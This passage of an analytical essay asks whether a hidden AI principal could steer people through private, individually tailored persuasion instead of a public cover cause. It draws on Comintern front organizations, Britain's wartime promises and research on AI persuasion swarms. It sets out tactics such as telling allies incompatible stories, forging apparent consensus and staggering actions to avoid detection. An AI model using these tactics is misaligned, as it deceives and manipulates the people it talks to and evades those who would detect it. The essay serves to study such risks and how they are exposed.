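# Whether personalized AI persuasion removes the need for a shared public cover cause

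## What a shared cover cause does, and what private stories would change

A cover cause is a goal that people sincerely hold and that someone else uses to direct their efforts, while hiding either this direction or its purpose. That hidden principal may be a person, a state or an artificial intelligence. The Soviet leadership was a hidden principal on a very large scale, working abroad through the Communist International (the Comintern, Moscow's association of the world's communist parties) and through public causes such as anti-fascism. Because the causes were public, everyone could watch them change when Soviet interests changed, as they did with the 1939 pact between Moscow and Nazi Germany. An AI that talks privately with many people might not need a public cause. It could give each person a separate reason to help, and would then have no public position to reverse.

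In an invented example, a shipowner wants to stop a rival from building a harbour in a bay. Few people will campaign for a shipowner's profits, so he secretly funds a society, Friends of the Bay, whose stated purpose is to protect the seabirds that nest there. The shipowner is the hidden principal, and protecting the birds is the cover cause. Friends of the Bay is a front organization, a body that appears independent but takes its direction from a hidden principal. The birdwatchers who join are allies, people who knowingly help the stated cause without knowing the principal's real aim. They may be sensible people whose beliefs about the birds are all true.

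Real fronts looked much like this. The U.S. *Internal Security Act of 1950* defined a communist front by who controlled it and what it mainly existed to support. In the Act, Congress also found that fronts received money and other help from people who would have refused it had they known who was in control. Congress was making the case for a law and measured nothing, but the finding does explain why anyone would build a front. *The Registration of Communist-Front Organizations* (1965), a law review note that relies heavily on a Senate handbook and court opinions, describes how fronts were usually built. A small group of sympathizers chose an attractive reform, canvassed for supporters and installed a prominent person as president. If the president was only a figurehead, a committee or an executive secretary ran the organization.

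### Three jobs

A shared cover cause gives each of the hidden principal's allies a reason to act, lets them act together, and lets them vouch for one another. Anyone who proposes replacing it with private stories has to explain how each of these would still happen.

Supplying a reason is the easy part, and principals were fitting reasons to their audiences long before computers. The political scientist Harold Lasswell (1951), in *The Strategy of Soviet Propaganda*, observed that the Soviet network of nominally independent bodies had one place for housewives angry about prices, another for mothers who hated war, and others for humanitarians of every kind. The law review note lists appeals by occupation, race and religion. This tailoring was coarse, because everyone within a group got the same cause. A tailored story, meaning a reason for acting written for one person or group and not shown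 to others, can be fitted to a single individual. The birdwatcher hears about nests, the fisherman about his catch, and the householder on the shore about noise. Private stories ought to motivate people at least as well as a public cause, since each person can be given a reason he cares about.

Acting together is harder, because it depends on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge*. The political scientist Michael Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, explains why this matters to organizers. Suppose a million people are each willing to march if a million others march. If each of them learns about the march in secret, each has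 a reason to go, but nobody goes, because each needs to know that the others know about it and that they know he knows. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, add that people infer common knowledge from seeing an event happen in front of others who can also see them, rather than working through the endless series in their heads.

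In a laboratory experiment, people tried to cooperate far more often when they had common knowledge of the benefit. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, paired players as butchers and bakers. Each player could work alone for a certain profit, or try to combine hot dogs with buns for a larger profit that they earned only if their partner made the same choice. The experimenters varied whether players learned of the joint profit privately, through a messenger who informed both, or over a loudspeaker. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette, for *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), that about 15 percent tried to cooperate on private knowledge, about 50 percent on shared knowledge and 85 percent on common knowledge.

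Those percentages come from an online game between strangers and should not be applied to a political campaign, but the effect runs in the same direction outside the laboratory. In Chwe's account, Chinese footbinding lasted for a thousand years partly because a family that gave it up alone would have had trouble marrying off its daughter. It collapsed within a generation once societies of parents publicly pledged to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet. Chwe also reports an experiment in a Mexican village, where a radio drama against domestic violence had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it at home on a CD, but did have an effect when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting.

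Private stories may partly be able to bring about joint action. An AI that talks to two allies can tell the birdwatcher that the fisherman is also willing to block the road on Tuesday, and tell the fisherman the same about the birdwatcher. In the butcher-and-baker game, about half of the players took the risk when they had this sort of shared knowledge. Some allies may also assume, without being told, that each knows what the other knows, and so on without end. In one of the two studies by De Freitas and colleagues, 17.5 percent of participants attributed this endlessly layered knowledge to people who had seen an event separately, each unaware of the other, compared with 89.5 percent for people who had seen it in plain view of each other.

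But each message the messenger sends this way tells one ally that another exists, and so tells him whom to ask. A principal that relies on private stories therefore has to trade off keeping its allies isolated against coordinating them. How serious this is depends on the task. A march needs a crowd, but an official can leave a permit application in a drawer without anyone's help, and a donor or an engineer who copies a file can also act alone. If a principal's plans consist of such solitary acts, the loss of common knowledge may hardly matter.

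The last thing a shared cover cause does is let people vouch for it. When a respected biologist agrees to be president of Friends of the Bay, others infer that a sensible person has looked at the society and found it sound. Members can reassure each other in the same way because they are all talking about the same thing. An ally with a private story has no fellow believers to reassure him. He can vouch for the teller ("it has never steered me wrong"), but he cannot ask a friend whether the story is true without revealing it, and the friend may have been told a different one.

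A hidden AI might get round this by faking the witnesses. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that a single operator could use many apparently independent voices to persuade people that a consensus exists. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician who finds a false claim confirmed by a think-tank report, letters from constituents and a remark from the chief of staff, all of which trace back to the same AI. If these warnings are right, an AI that relies on private stories could forge the vouching it needs.

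### How a public cause binds its principal

Suppose the shipowner now buys out his rival, so he wants the harbour built instead of stopped. Friends of the Bay, the society he created, has spent two years telling the town that the harbour will destroy the nests. He can let the society keep campaigning against what he now wants, or he can have it announce that the harbour is good for birds. The second option is a reversal, which is a change in what allies are asked to support, made because the hidden principal's interests have changed.

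He could also close the society down. The law review note describes alleged fronts that dissolved before their cases ended, and the worry that such groups would reappear under new names. Closing the society would avoid the embarrassing announcement, but he would lose his allies, who would go on opposing the harbour without him.

Kreps, a researcher at the University of Utah, and colleagues asked how people view politicians who change their minds about the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Leaders who had taken a moral stance looked inspiring at first but ended up looking worse once they changed it. Cover causes are usually moral ones because those attract sincere allies. The moral appeal that helps a cause recruit therefore also makes it harder to abandon without losing respect.

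A damaged reputation falls short of exposure, which is the discovery that a hidden principal stands behind the cause. The birdwatchers may conclude only that their president is weak or has gone soft on developers. The timing points to the shipowner, because the society changed its mind in the same month he changed his. Congress tried to turn this kind of inference into a legal test. Its criteria for identifying a front included the extent to which a group's positions never deviated from those of the communist movement or a communist government. In 1961 the Supreme Court, ruling on the Communist Party itself, accepted a consistent disposition to follow a foreign government's policies, whatever their content, as proof of control.

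Opponents of the criterion about matching positions had a point when Congress debated it, because an honest group may agree with a foreign government out of conviction for years. Conviction is a much harder explanation to accept when the government reverses its position and the group still agrees with it. Reversals were therefore very useful to anyone trying to distinguish fronts from groups that were merely sympathetic.

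### What an AI could do that a human organizer could not

Human organizers have always been able to tell different people different things, but the labour involved limited them. Lasswell counted the presses and hours of work that propaganda required, and private stories are about the most labour-intensive kind, since someone has to learn about the listener, compose the story, deliver it and remember who heard what. Even propaganda produced on an industrial scale was imprecise. Schroeder and colleagues point to the Russian Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

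Language models remove most of the labour. Schroeder and colleagues describe a swarm of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common objective while varying what they say and how they say it. One operator could run thousands of these personas, fit the message to each community's beliefs, and build what the researchers call "segmented realities" that keep the groups apart. This remains a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, though the components are advancing quickly.

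Unlike a swarm, which conceals who is speaking, an AI adviser could speak openly under its own name and conceal only its aim. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes this arrangement, which is closer to how people use AI now. The adviser knows its listener from long acquaintance and has earned trust by being useful. It can present a request to a politician as a way to serve constituents and help with re-election. It may not have to lie much, because choosing which true evidence to show will often be enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) shows that the persuasive skill is no longer hypothetical. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that much of a model's persuasive force comes from the number of factual claims it makes rather than from fitting them to the listener.

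An AI may find it harder to keep its stories consistent than a swindler, who remembers what he told each victim. Copies of a model in separate conversations do not automatically know what the other copies have said, so without a shared memory the AI could contradict itself by accident. The same essay concedes that mass persuasion is harder without such a memory. It suggests that the copies could coordinate through shared documents, and it advises governments against large memory banks that span many users because these would make mass persuasion easier.

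Suppose private conversations replaced the society in the harbour story. When the shipowner's interests changed, his AI would tell the birdwatcher that revised plans will spare the nests, and the fisherman that the new quay will have berths for small boats. Each ally would see one modest change, and neither could tell that the other had also been told a new story that week.

### Stories that change and stories that clash

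Lasswell opened his lecture by remarking that Soviet propaganda was inconsistent "whether you look at it through time or at the same time." A single person with a good memory or a pile of old newspapers can catch a story that changes over time. But no listener can alone catch a conflict between stories told to different people, because each has heard only one of them. Two of the tailored stories have to be compared, which can happen when the allies talk to each other, an outsider such as a journalist collects both versions, or a machine matches the records.

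Private stories reduce the risk that public claims will contradict each other over time, but they add the risk that stories told to different people will conflict. Whether the hidden principal benefits overall depends on whether private stories can do all three jobs of a shared cause and whether anyone would discover the contradictions between them.

Private stories can differ without contradicting each other. If the birdwatcher hears about nests and the fisherman about his catch, both stories can be true, and honest campaigners vary their pitch like this every day. But the AI might also tell contradictory stories, promising the fisherman that the bay will stay open to boats once the harbour is defeated, and the birdwatcher that it will become a reserve closed to boats. A careful principal would prefer stories that merely differ, and can often manage with them. It comes under pressure to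 contradict itself when its allies want incompatible things, as these two do.

Even if people discover that their stories contradict each other, they may only become doubtful. If the fisherman and the birdwatcher heard their stories from two personas with different names, each may decide that the other's friend is misinformed. If both heard them from the same AI adviser, they know that one source told both stories, but they still have to work out whether it was scheming or just wrong.

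People also don't compare evidence just because each of them holds some. Chwe describes survivors of sexual assault by the same perpetrator who each know what he did but don't know that anyone else does. Callisto, a reporting system then in development, would hold a survivor's evidence and forward it to the authorities once a second person named the same man. Without such a system, the survivors may never put their evidence together.

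Any case of this sort, whether it comes from an archive, an experiment or chatbot logs, therefore raises four questions: who heard what, whether the listeners could compare what they heard, what exposed the hidden principal and when, and whether exposure mattered. The date matters because a discovery made after the harbour vote is unlikely to affect the outcome. Official methods of exposure can be very slow. In the law review note, contested cases against alleged fronts took a little under six years on average.

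Allies may stay even after they learn the truth, so the question of whether exposure mattered should not be skipped. Congress assumed in 1950 that they would leave. Schroeder and colleagues think some operators may welcome discovery, because news of manipulation can spread as much confusion as the manipulation itself. The essay on persuasive AIs suggests that a person who watches one AI catch another in a falsehood may dismiss it as the sort of mistake these systems make and carry on as before.

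## The Comintern's public reversals, 1935 to 1941

Until 1935 the Comintern, which was preparing for a workers' revolution, ruled out coalitions with other workers' parties and called social democrats "social fascists". This left the German opponents of Nazism badly divided. In July 1935 its seventh congress reversed the policy and adopted the Popular Front, an alliance with all "progressive forces" against fascism. Siegelbaum's *Popular Front* traces the change to Soviet diplomacy. As Nazi Germany grew more aggressive, the Soviet government had joined the League of Nations in 1934 and signed mutual assistance treaties with France and Czechoslovakia in 1935. Under the new policy, Communists took up patriotism, made electoral pacts with the socialists they had been denouncing, and in 1936 belonged to winning coalitions in France and Spain.

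This was already a reversal, made because Soviet interests had changed, but it brought the parties closer to the people they hoped to recruit. Workers' International News, a rival paper on the British left which had no reason to exaggerate the party's growth, estimated in 1939 that the British party had grown more than fivefold in five years of campaigning against Hitler.

Moscow led the Communist parties openly, and many Communists were proud of it. But a non-Communist who joined an anti-fascist committee could not easily tell whether Moscow directed the committee too, or whether its anti-fascism would continue once the Soviet Union no longer needed it.

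One such committee was the American League for Peace and Democracy, which Communists and pacifists had founded in 1933 under another name. Culture-of-peace.info's *The American Peace Movements* credits it with more than two million members by 1935, through affiliated unions and churches. In 1939 the League itself claimed around seven million, counting 1,023 affiliated organizations, but only some 20,000 people paid dues. TriCollege Libraries' *American League for Peace and Democracy Collected Records* describes a "paper membership" of several million. Union members could belong to the League without having heard of it, so the number of dues payers is a better guide to how many people Moscow could disappoint.

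The House Special Committee on Un-American Activities was hostile to the League, but it took sworn testimony on who ran it. In the committee's *Investigation of Un-American Propaganda Activities in the United States* (1940), the League's chairman and the Communist Party's financial secretary both put the party's contribution at two or three thousand dollars a year, about 15 percent of the League's budget. The chairman of the Washington branch testified that 700 government employees were members. The committee called the League a front, but thought the vast majority of its members simply believed in peace and democracy.

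On 14 August 1939, 400 prominent Americans published an appeal for closer cooperation with the Soviet Union. Soviet Russia Today's *Open Letter of the 400* (1939) lists the writers Dashiell Hammett, Langston Hughes, James Thurber and Richard Wright among the signers. The signers called it a "fantastic falsehood" that the Soviet Union and the totalitarian states were basically alike. The first of their ten points was that the Soviet Union was a consistent bulwark against war and aggression.

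Nine days later the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany. *Soviet Russia Today*, a magazine for sympathizers, published both the letter and an editorial explaining the pact in its September issue. According to the summary in Marxists Internet Archive's *Early American Marxism*, the editorial blamed Britain and France for refusing to go beyond words to stop Hitler.

### Orders that came late

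The Comintern did not know what was happening either. Law & Liberty's *Whiplash* bases its chronology on the Comintern's ciphered cables, which became available after the Soviet collapse. On 22 August the Comintern assured its parties that the talks with Germany were meant to press Britain and France into an agreement, and urged them to fight German fascism even harder. On 27 August its leaders asked Stalin whether the French Communists should go on opposing German aggression, and he did not answer at once. On 5 September, after the war had begun, the Comintern's head, Georgi Dimitrov, was drafting a resolution that still named German militarism as the greatest danger.

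A few days later Stalin told Dimitrov that the war was between two groups of capitalist countries, and that it would be fine if Germany shook the position of the richest capitalist countries. Dimitrov turned this into a document for all the Communist parties, telling them that fascist and democratic countries no longer differed. After a second German-Soviet treaty at the end of September, the Comintern named the countries fighting Germany as the main enemy.

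By then the parties had committed themselves in print. In early September, 650 American delegates met in Chicago, after which the party's leaders, Browder and Foster (1939), wrote to President Roosevelt and Congress about the need for national unity. The party then received two coded messages from Moscow, which appear in *Two Soviet messages to the CPUSA in 1939* (Jaffe, 1975). In the first, Moscow declared that "Fascism is now secondary" and that the party must stop trailing behind Roosevelt. In the second, it told Communists to prevent "the mass anti-fascist sentiment built up by us" from helping the British and French governments. Moscow was complaining that its cover cause had worked too well, which hidden principals seldom do so plainly. By February 1940, according to an advertisement in The Communist (1940), Browder was attacking Roosevelt's "hunger-and-war program".

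The British party had a bigger reversal to make. Its central committee agreed unanimously on 2 September to support the war, and on 14 September it published *How to Win the War*, a pamphlet by its general secretary, Harry Pollitt. The same day, Moscow Radio called the war imperialist and predatory. According to the London Review of Books' *Goodbye to the Comintern*, a telegram with the details reached the party's newspaper, the *Daily Worker*, and Pollitt suppressed it, but he could not suppress the press reports that followed. When the committee met again on 24 September, he told its members that they were all like rabbits in front of a snake. That evening Dave Springhall, the party's representative at the Comintern, arrived at Pollitt's home from Moscow with the Comintern's position on the war.

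In early October the committee voted by 21 to 3 to oppose the war. The *Daily Worker* announced the new position the next morning. Pollitt gave up his post, and Rajani Palme Dutt, the chief advocate of the change, replaced him. Phillips (2015), in *Anti-fascist or Imperialist War?*, counts thirteen leaders who had at least tacitly backed the war in September and now voted against it. Dutt had seen the turn coming only slightly sooner than most. According to *Revolutionary History*, a colleague revealed to the committee that Dutt had called Pollitt's pamphlet one of the finest things Pollitt had written. In November Dutt (1939) told British workers that they had no interest in being the tools of their "millionaire rulers".

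### Who left, who stayed and why

According to Chary's *Communist Party USA in the 1940s* (2021), the American party had about 70,000 members before the pact and lost many of them afterwards. Browder received 46,000 votes in the 1940 presidential election, a little more than half his 1936 total. The pact may not account for the whole fall, because he had also been convicted of passport violations by then. Most European and American Communists kept looking to Moscow for guidance, according to Law & Liberty.

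Some of those who stayed were unusually frank about their reasons. Maurice Cornforth, a regional organizer on the British central committee, argued on 24 September for the military defeat of fascism. A week later he said that anyone who lost faith in the Soviet Union was "done for" as a Communist, and that a socialist state in its position could do no wrong. Pollitt voted against the new line. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Mr. Pollitt Explains* (1939) reports that he said publicly in October that the differences had nothing to do with Soviet policy. In November he pledged to support the line unreservedly. In 1956 he said that he had considered the war anti-fascist in 1939 and still did.

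Historians have argued about how sincere the others were. In Phillips's survey, Hugo Dewar thought everything depended on the Soviet Union's view, while John Callaghan held that the leaders deferred to Moscow out of conviction. Phillips concludes that Soviet and Comintern authority triggered the change, but that the leaders could also draw on an old distrust of the British government's war aims. They also remembered 1914, when most of Europe's socialist parties had failed to oppose the First World War, and did not want to repeat the mistake. This is believable, because a party that had called its government imperialist for twenty years already had reasons to do so again.

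Sympathizers outside the party were not bound by its discipline, yet most of the British ones forgave the pact itself. History Today's *The End of British Communism* reports that John Strachey, who helped choose titles for the Left Book Club, excused it as a defensive measure, and that the *New Statesman* blamed it on the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. But these sympathizers could not forgive the British party's new line. The club's founder, Victor Gollancz, wrote in May 1940 of reading the *Daily Worker* with "a sense of almost intolerable shame". The German writer Heinrich Mann, in exile in France, thought Stalin wise to stay out of the war but condemned the French Communists for spreading defeatism in the factories.

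The local parties deserve more of the blame than Moscow, even though Moscow gave the orders and they obeyed. Great powers often make cynical treaties to protect themselves, but the local parties had asked people for four years to put the defeat of fascism first. They broke those people's trust directly when they announced that it made no difference who won.

The American League tried to follow the new line and broke up. Its Washington branch defended the pact as "the only real contribution to the security of Poland" and insisted that it was not an agreement to partition that country, though a secret provision of the pact did partition it. Mrs. Clinton Barr, a member of the League's national committee, had agreed to give a radio address, but the secretary of the Wisconsin Communist Party rewrote it and removed uncomplimentary references to Hitler. She refused to deliver it and resigned. The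 League disbanded in 1940.

A. Philip Randolph took longer to break with his Communist partners, though he had never been naive about them. He was a Black socialist who led the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a railway union, and Communists had attacked him for years. According to the historian Eric Arnesen, the spread of fascism and the party's conduct after a 1935 riot in Harlem persuaded him that an alliance might be useful. In 1936 he became the first president of the National Negro Congress, which brought together liberals, socialists and Communists. John P. Davis, a lawyer close to the party, ran the organization day to day.

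The break came at a meeting in Washington in April 1940, eight months after the pact. *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal, 1944) gives the attendance as around 900 Black and 400 white delegates. Davis supported the party's campaign to keep America out of the war. Randolph told the delegates that the Soviet Union was totalitarian and that the American party depended on its orders. Communists walked out while he was speaking, and by the end a third of the audience remained. Randolph declined to stand again as president. In his union's journal, he explained that the congress had come to rely on money from the party and from the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, and that it was not "truly a Negro Congress".

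Many of the delegates did not see what Randolph saw. The political scientist Ralph Bunche, whom Myrdal quotes, thought that the subtler aspects of the line escaped most of the rank and file, who followed the speeches when they turned to lynching and the vote. They had joined for causes that the reversal did not affect. Historians still disagree about how far Communists controlled the congress before 1940. Arnesen thinks they were its driving force from early on but did not directly control it. The congress continued after Randolph left, now campaigning against the war, but Myrdal judged in 1944 that it had become unimportant.

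### June 1941

With the League gone, the party's allies gathered in the American Peace Mobilization, which grew out of a conference in Chicago at the end of August 1940. More than 20,000 people attended the conference, according to TriCollege Libraries' *American People's Mobilization Collected Records*. The organization's national council included Langston Hughes and Richard Wright, who had both signed the open letter a year before. In May 1941 it began picketing the White House, and over the next six weeks 1,784 people marched there for a total of 1,029 hours. Congressional investigators were already suspicious before the next reversal. The Washington Star (1941) reported in mid-May that they were about to open a public inquiry.

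The picket ended on Saturday 21 June. The Washington Post's *White House Pickets Stop at 1,029 Hours* (1941) reported that Frederick Field, the executive secretary, stood on the base of the White House fence and called for the movement to reach every community in the country. The next day Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and that same day the American Peace Mobilization became the American People's Mobilization. It took the slogan "For Victory Over Fascism" and began to call for aid to Britain and the Soviet Union, but it no longer existed by October.

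Chary writes that the pickets came back to the White House with new placards, but the *Post* reported them leaving for their homes the day before the invasion. The change of name and slogan is damaging even if the pickets did not return.

In Britain, the Communist MP William Gallacher told the House of Commons on 24 June that there would soon be "a considerable shifting of attitude" and that he would not be the only one to shift. The next day, according to a newspaper report reprinted in the Socialist Party of Great Britain's *50 Years Ago*, he said his party now supported full cooperation with the government. Pollitt was general secretary again in July. The Comintern told its parties to drop all talk of revolution, and warned the few that continued it that they were helping Hitler by frightening conservatives.

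The reversal of 1941, the second in two years, did not destroy the parties' remaining credibility. The American party reached its peak during the war, at about 75,000 members. Like the reversal of 1935, that of 1941 moved Communists toward what their neighbours already thought, and from December the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting on the same side. Of the three reversals, only that of 1939, which required people to give up something they cared about, badly damaged the parties. Three cases are not many, and a world war was going on, but allies seem to have cared more about where a reversal took them than about the reversal itself.

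### What gave the steering away

People had accused the fronts of taking orders from Moscow long before the pact, and with good evidence. In 1933 Browder told the Comintern's executive that the American League's program was "politically satisfactory", then published the report in one of his own books. Former party leaders testified about money and instructions. The House committee eventually listed 25 kinds of evidence that Moscow controlled the American party. Most, such as the Comintern's statutes, visits to Moscow and subsidies, have nothing to do with changes in the party line.

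Accusations of this sort were easy to dismiss because many of the accusers were defectors, political opponents or rivals on the left. The 400 signers answered a manifesto that equated Soviet Russia with the fascist states by saying that some of the people behind it had spent years maligning the Soviet people. After the pact, readers no longer had to trust the accusers, because they could compare the *Daily Worker* of early September with that of early October.

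The reversals also showed whether the League would follow Moscow against its own stated purpose. The older evidence had left this open, since a subsidy of 15 percent is good evidence that Communists wanted the League to exist but only weak evidence that it would obey them. Until August 1939 the question was hard to settle, because opposing Hitler and helping the Soviet Union called for the same actions.

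The British and American Communist parties reversed their positions within the same few weeks of 1939. A British Communist could honestly have decided that he did not trust Chamberlain to fight fascism, but that does not explain the reversal of the American party, which was living under Roosevelt in a neutral country. Much of this happened in public. The Communist International (1939), the Comintern's monthly journal, came out in six languages, and its October issue dwelt on how English and French imperialists had forced a dictated peace on Germany after the previous war.

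The British party's reversal in June 1941 is even harder to explain as coincidence. The party had kept opposing the war for a year after Churchill replaced Chamberlain. It reversed its position after Germany attacked the Soviet Union on the weekend of 21 June, although the British government, its empire and its war aims stayed the same.

A convinced Communist could reply that this was reason enough. The congress of 1935 had called the defence of the Soviet Union the "paramount duty" of Communists everywhere, and anyone who accepted this could adopt each position in turn without changing his principles. The reply does little to justify the reversals to the fronts' members, who had never accepted that duty and now learned that their own cause came second to it.

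Documents that prove the steering in detail emerged far too late to matter. The minutes of the British debates stayed in Moscow until 1989, when the party was too divided about other things to care much. But contemporaries could see the steering within weeks. In October 1939, *Great Britain*, an article in the American magazine Time, reported the withdrawn pamphlet, the "correction" of the September manifesto and Pollitt's fall.

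### If the explanations had been private

If Moscow had been able, in August 1939, to privately give each member of the American League and each sympathizer in Britain a separate reason to stop working against Germany, most of the published record would never have existed. Pollitt would have had no pamphlet to withdraw, the Peace Mobilization would have had no slogan to change, and there would have been no dated statements for anyone to compare.

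The British sympathizers are the best evidence that this would have helped. They forgave the pact and left over what the party was printing, so without the printing many of them might have stayed. The Comintern's secret messages also support this. It instructed the German party to call for an alliance that included National Socialist workers, and some officials suggested not publishing the text. It told the Americans that their policy could not be the same as in Britain and France. Instructions like these stayed secret for decades, while people saw through the public line within weeks. However, the instructions went to disciplined party officials, who had reasons to keep quiet that an ordinary member of the League did not.

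Mrs. Barr's resignation suggests that keeping an instruction private may not prevent its detection. The edit to her speech was as private as an instruction can be, since it involved one listener and one text. She still caught it because she knew what she thought of Hitler, and then she told Congress. A cleverer editor would have given her a tailored story, perhaps that the station's lawyers objected to the remarks. That might have worked once, but it would not have worked for long on someone who had joined the League to oppose fascism and kept being given reasons not to.

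The second coded message to the American party shows that Moscow understood this difficulty. Anti-fascist feeling was real and widespread, and the Comintern had spent four years strengthening it. Private stories would have had to overcome that feeling in one person at a time. No story could have hidden the pact, which was an act of the Soviet state and front-page news.

The allies' conduct would also have remained visible. To be useful to Moscow, they had to act differently that autumn, for example by dropping the boycott of German goods or opposing aid to Britain and France. If thousands of former anti-fascists had done so in the same week, each for his own private reason, their neighbours and the newspapers would have noticed and asked what they had in common. Moscow could have spread the changes over a year to make them less conspicuous, but the war was being decided in the meantime. Silence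 would have been easier to hide than action, except at newspapers, whose readers would have noticed if the criticism of Hitler stopped.

Moscow could also have avoided reversing anyone by letting its anti-fascists fall idle and calling on pacifists, who would have opposed the war without changing their minds. To some extent this happened in public, when the League closed and the Peace Mobilization recruited from churches and peace clubs. If Moscow had done this privately, and nobody had moved between the groups, each ally would have had a consistent history. An outsider would have seen one set of campaigners go quiet and another become active, as tends to happen when a war begins. The drawback is that the principal must keep allies in reserve for interests it does not yet have.

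## Britain's separate wartime promises, 1915 to 1918

The Comintern gave all its allies the same causes and had to reverse them in public. Britain came closer to telling private stories during the First World War, when it was fighting the Ottoman Empire and wanted help from people with conflicting hopes for the empire's lands. It wrote privately to Hussein, the Sharif of Mecca, about Arab independence, while secretly agreeing with France to divide much of the same territory. It later announced support for a Jewish national home in Palestine. Everyone involved wanted the Ottomans beaten, but no single cause covered what each expected afterwards.

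### Who heard what

Between July 1915 and March 1916 Hussein exchanged ten letters with Sir Henry McMahon, the British High Commissioner in Egypt. Hussein asked Britain to recognise Arab independence across Syria, Mesopotamia (roughly modern Iraq) and nearly all of Arabia. McMahon tried to avoid the subject in his first reply, calling it "premature" to discuss boundaries in the heat of war (*The McMahon-Hussein correspondence, 1915-16*).

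Hussein insisted, and on 24 October 1915 McMahon accepted his boundaries with some exceptions. The Colonial Office's *Report of a Committee Set Up to Consider Certain Correspondence* (1939) gives the wording people have argued about ever since. McMahon excluded the parts of Syria "lying to the west of the districts of Damascus, Homs, Hama and Aleppo". In the remaining territory, he promised to support Arab independence wherever Britain was "free to act without detriment to the interests of her ally, France".

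Hussein began his revolt in June 1916. A few weeks earlier, Britain and France had concluded a secret agreement negotiated by Sir Mark Sykes and the French diplomat François Georges-Picot. Under the *Sykes-Picot Agreement* (1916, text in "The World and Japan" Database), the two governments would recognise an independent Arab state or confederation "under the suzerainty of an Arab chief". They also divided that state into French and British spheres and took other territory for themselves.

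| Territory | McMahon's letters to Hussein | Agreement with France |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Syrian coast | Outside the Arab area, though Hussein objected | French control |
| Damascus, Homs, Hama, Aleppo | Arab independence, with British advisers only | Arab state, with French advisers only |
| Baghdad and Basra | "Special administrative arrangements" for Britain | British control |
| Palestine | No mention by name | International administration, with Haifa and Acre going to Britain |

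The Balfour Declaration of 2 November 1917 was a public letter from the Foreign Secretary, Arthur Balfour, to Lord Rothschild, a leader of Britain's Jewish community. The government favoured "a national home for the Jewish people" in Palestine, provided that nothing harmed the "civil and religious rights" of the non-Jewish communities there. Meanwhile, according to the Arab delegates whose case the Colonial Office printed in 1939, the British had dropped thousands of leaflets on the people of Palestine, with a message from Hussein on one side and one from the British command on the other, announcing an agreement that secured Arab independence.

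### Contradictions and vague wording

The plainest contradiction is over European advisers, where no reading of the two texts reconciles Britain's promises. McMahon told Hussein that the Arabs would take such advisers only from Britain, but a few months later Britain gave France the sole right to supply them in Damascus and Aleppo.

Most of the other conflicts depend on vague wording. Hussein assumed that the British would occupy Baghdad and Basra only briefly and would pay him for it. A Foreign Office memorandum of 1918, in Qatar Digital Library's *Papers on British policy and the Arab movement*, noted that Britain had never agreed to a time limit or a payment. The British could follow the exact wording of what they had written while Hussein expected something different.

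Vague wording can leave a disagreement unresolved even when the parties meet and hear the same statement. In May 1917 Sykes and Picot visited Hussein, who told them in a statement read aloud on his behalf that he would be content if France followed the same policy on the Muslim coast of Syria as Britain did in Baghdad. Picot could take this as consent to French control, since the secret agreement gave Britain control of Baghdad. But Hussein thought the British would soon leave Baghdad. According to a report by T. E. Lawrence in the Qatar Digital Library, Hussein was "extremely pleased to have trapped M. Picot".

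The longest argument was over Palestine. Arab and British representatives went over the letters in London in 1939, and the Colonial Office published both cases. The Arab representatives pointed out that Hussein's boundaries included Palestine and that none of McMahon's exceptions mentioned it. Palestine lies well south of the four cities McMahon named, so the territory west of them should mean the coast of northern Syria. The British replied that McMahon's "districts" included the whole province governed from Damascus, which stretched south to the Gulf of Aqaba, and that Palestine lies west of that province. But two of the four cities, Homs and Hama, were not the capitals of any province. The historian Arnold Toynbee, who had analysed the letters for the Foreign Office, later argued that the British reading required McMahon either to be ignorant of Ottoman geography or to use one word in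 two senses in the same phrase.

The British representatives relied more heavily on the exception for French interests, because France had claimed Palestine in 1915. But when officials compared the English and Arabic versions of the letter in December 1920, they found that the translator had lost the qualification. Hussein had apparently read that Britain was free to act throughout the area without harming France. One official found this extremely awkward, because the English phrase had let Britain tell the French their rights were safe while telling the Arabs they would have to come to terms with France somewhere.

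British officials had not always read McMahon's letter as their government did in 1939. The 1918 memorandum in the Qatar Digital Library described the letter as committing Britain to Palestine's "inclusion in the boundaries of Arab independence". In 1939, however, the Lord Chancellor, who led the British side, said that every government since 1915 had firmly believed that the letters excluded Palestine.

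Historians also disagree about whether the British meant to deceive anyone. Those who think so can quote a private letter of December 1915, in which McMahon called the negotiations "largely a matter of words" and said the aim was to detach the Arabs from the enemy. Albert Hourani thought the argument over the agreements could never end because their drafters had meant them to have more than one meaning. Elie Kedourie, however, denied that the October letter was a treaty and argued that Hussein had broken his own promises about the revolt. Some historians reject the view that Britain cheated a national movement, and see the revolt as Hussein's personal bid for an empire.

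British policy was also muddled. According to the T. E. Lawrence Society, the officials in Cairo who were encouraging Hussein in early 1916 did not know that London was approving a draft of the agreement with France. In 1939 Britain argued that Sykes sympathised with the Arabs and believed that the exceptions in McMahon's letter left room for what he was negotiating. If so, one government told two allies incompatible things without anyone planning to, much as copies of an AI model might if they did not share a memory.

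### The copy in Petrograd

The secret agreement came to light through Russia, not through Hussein or the French. Britain and France had shared it with the Russian foreign ministry because Russia had joined the partition and was to receive Erzerum, Trebizond and other provinces in eastern Turkey. Marx Memorial Library's *Sykes-Picot (1916) and revelation of the Secret Treaties (1917)* describes how Trotsky found the agreement in the tsarist files after the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917.

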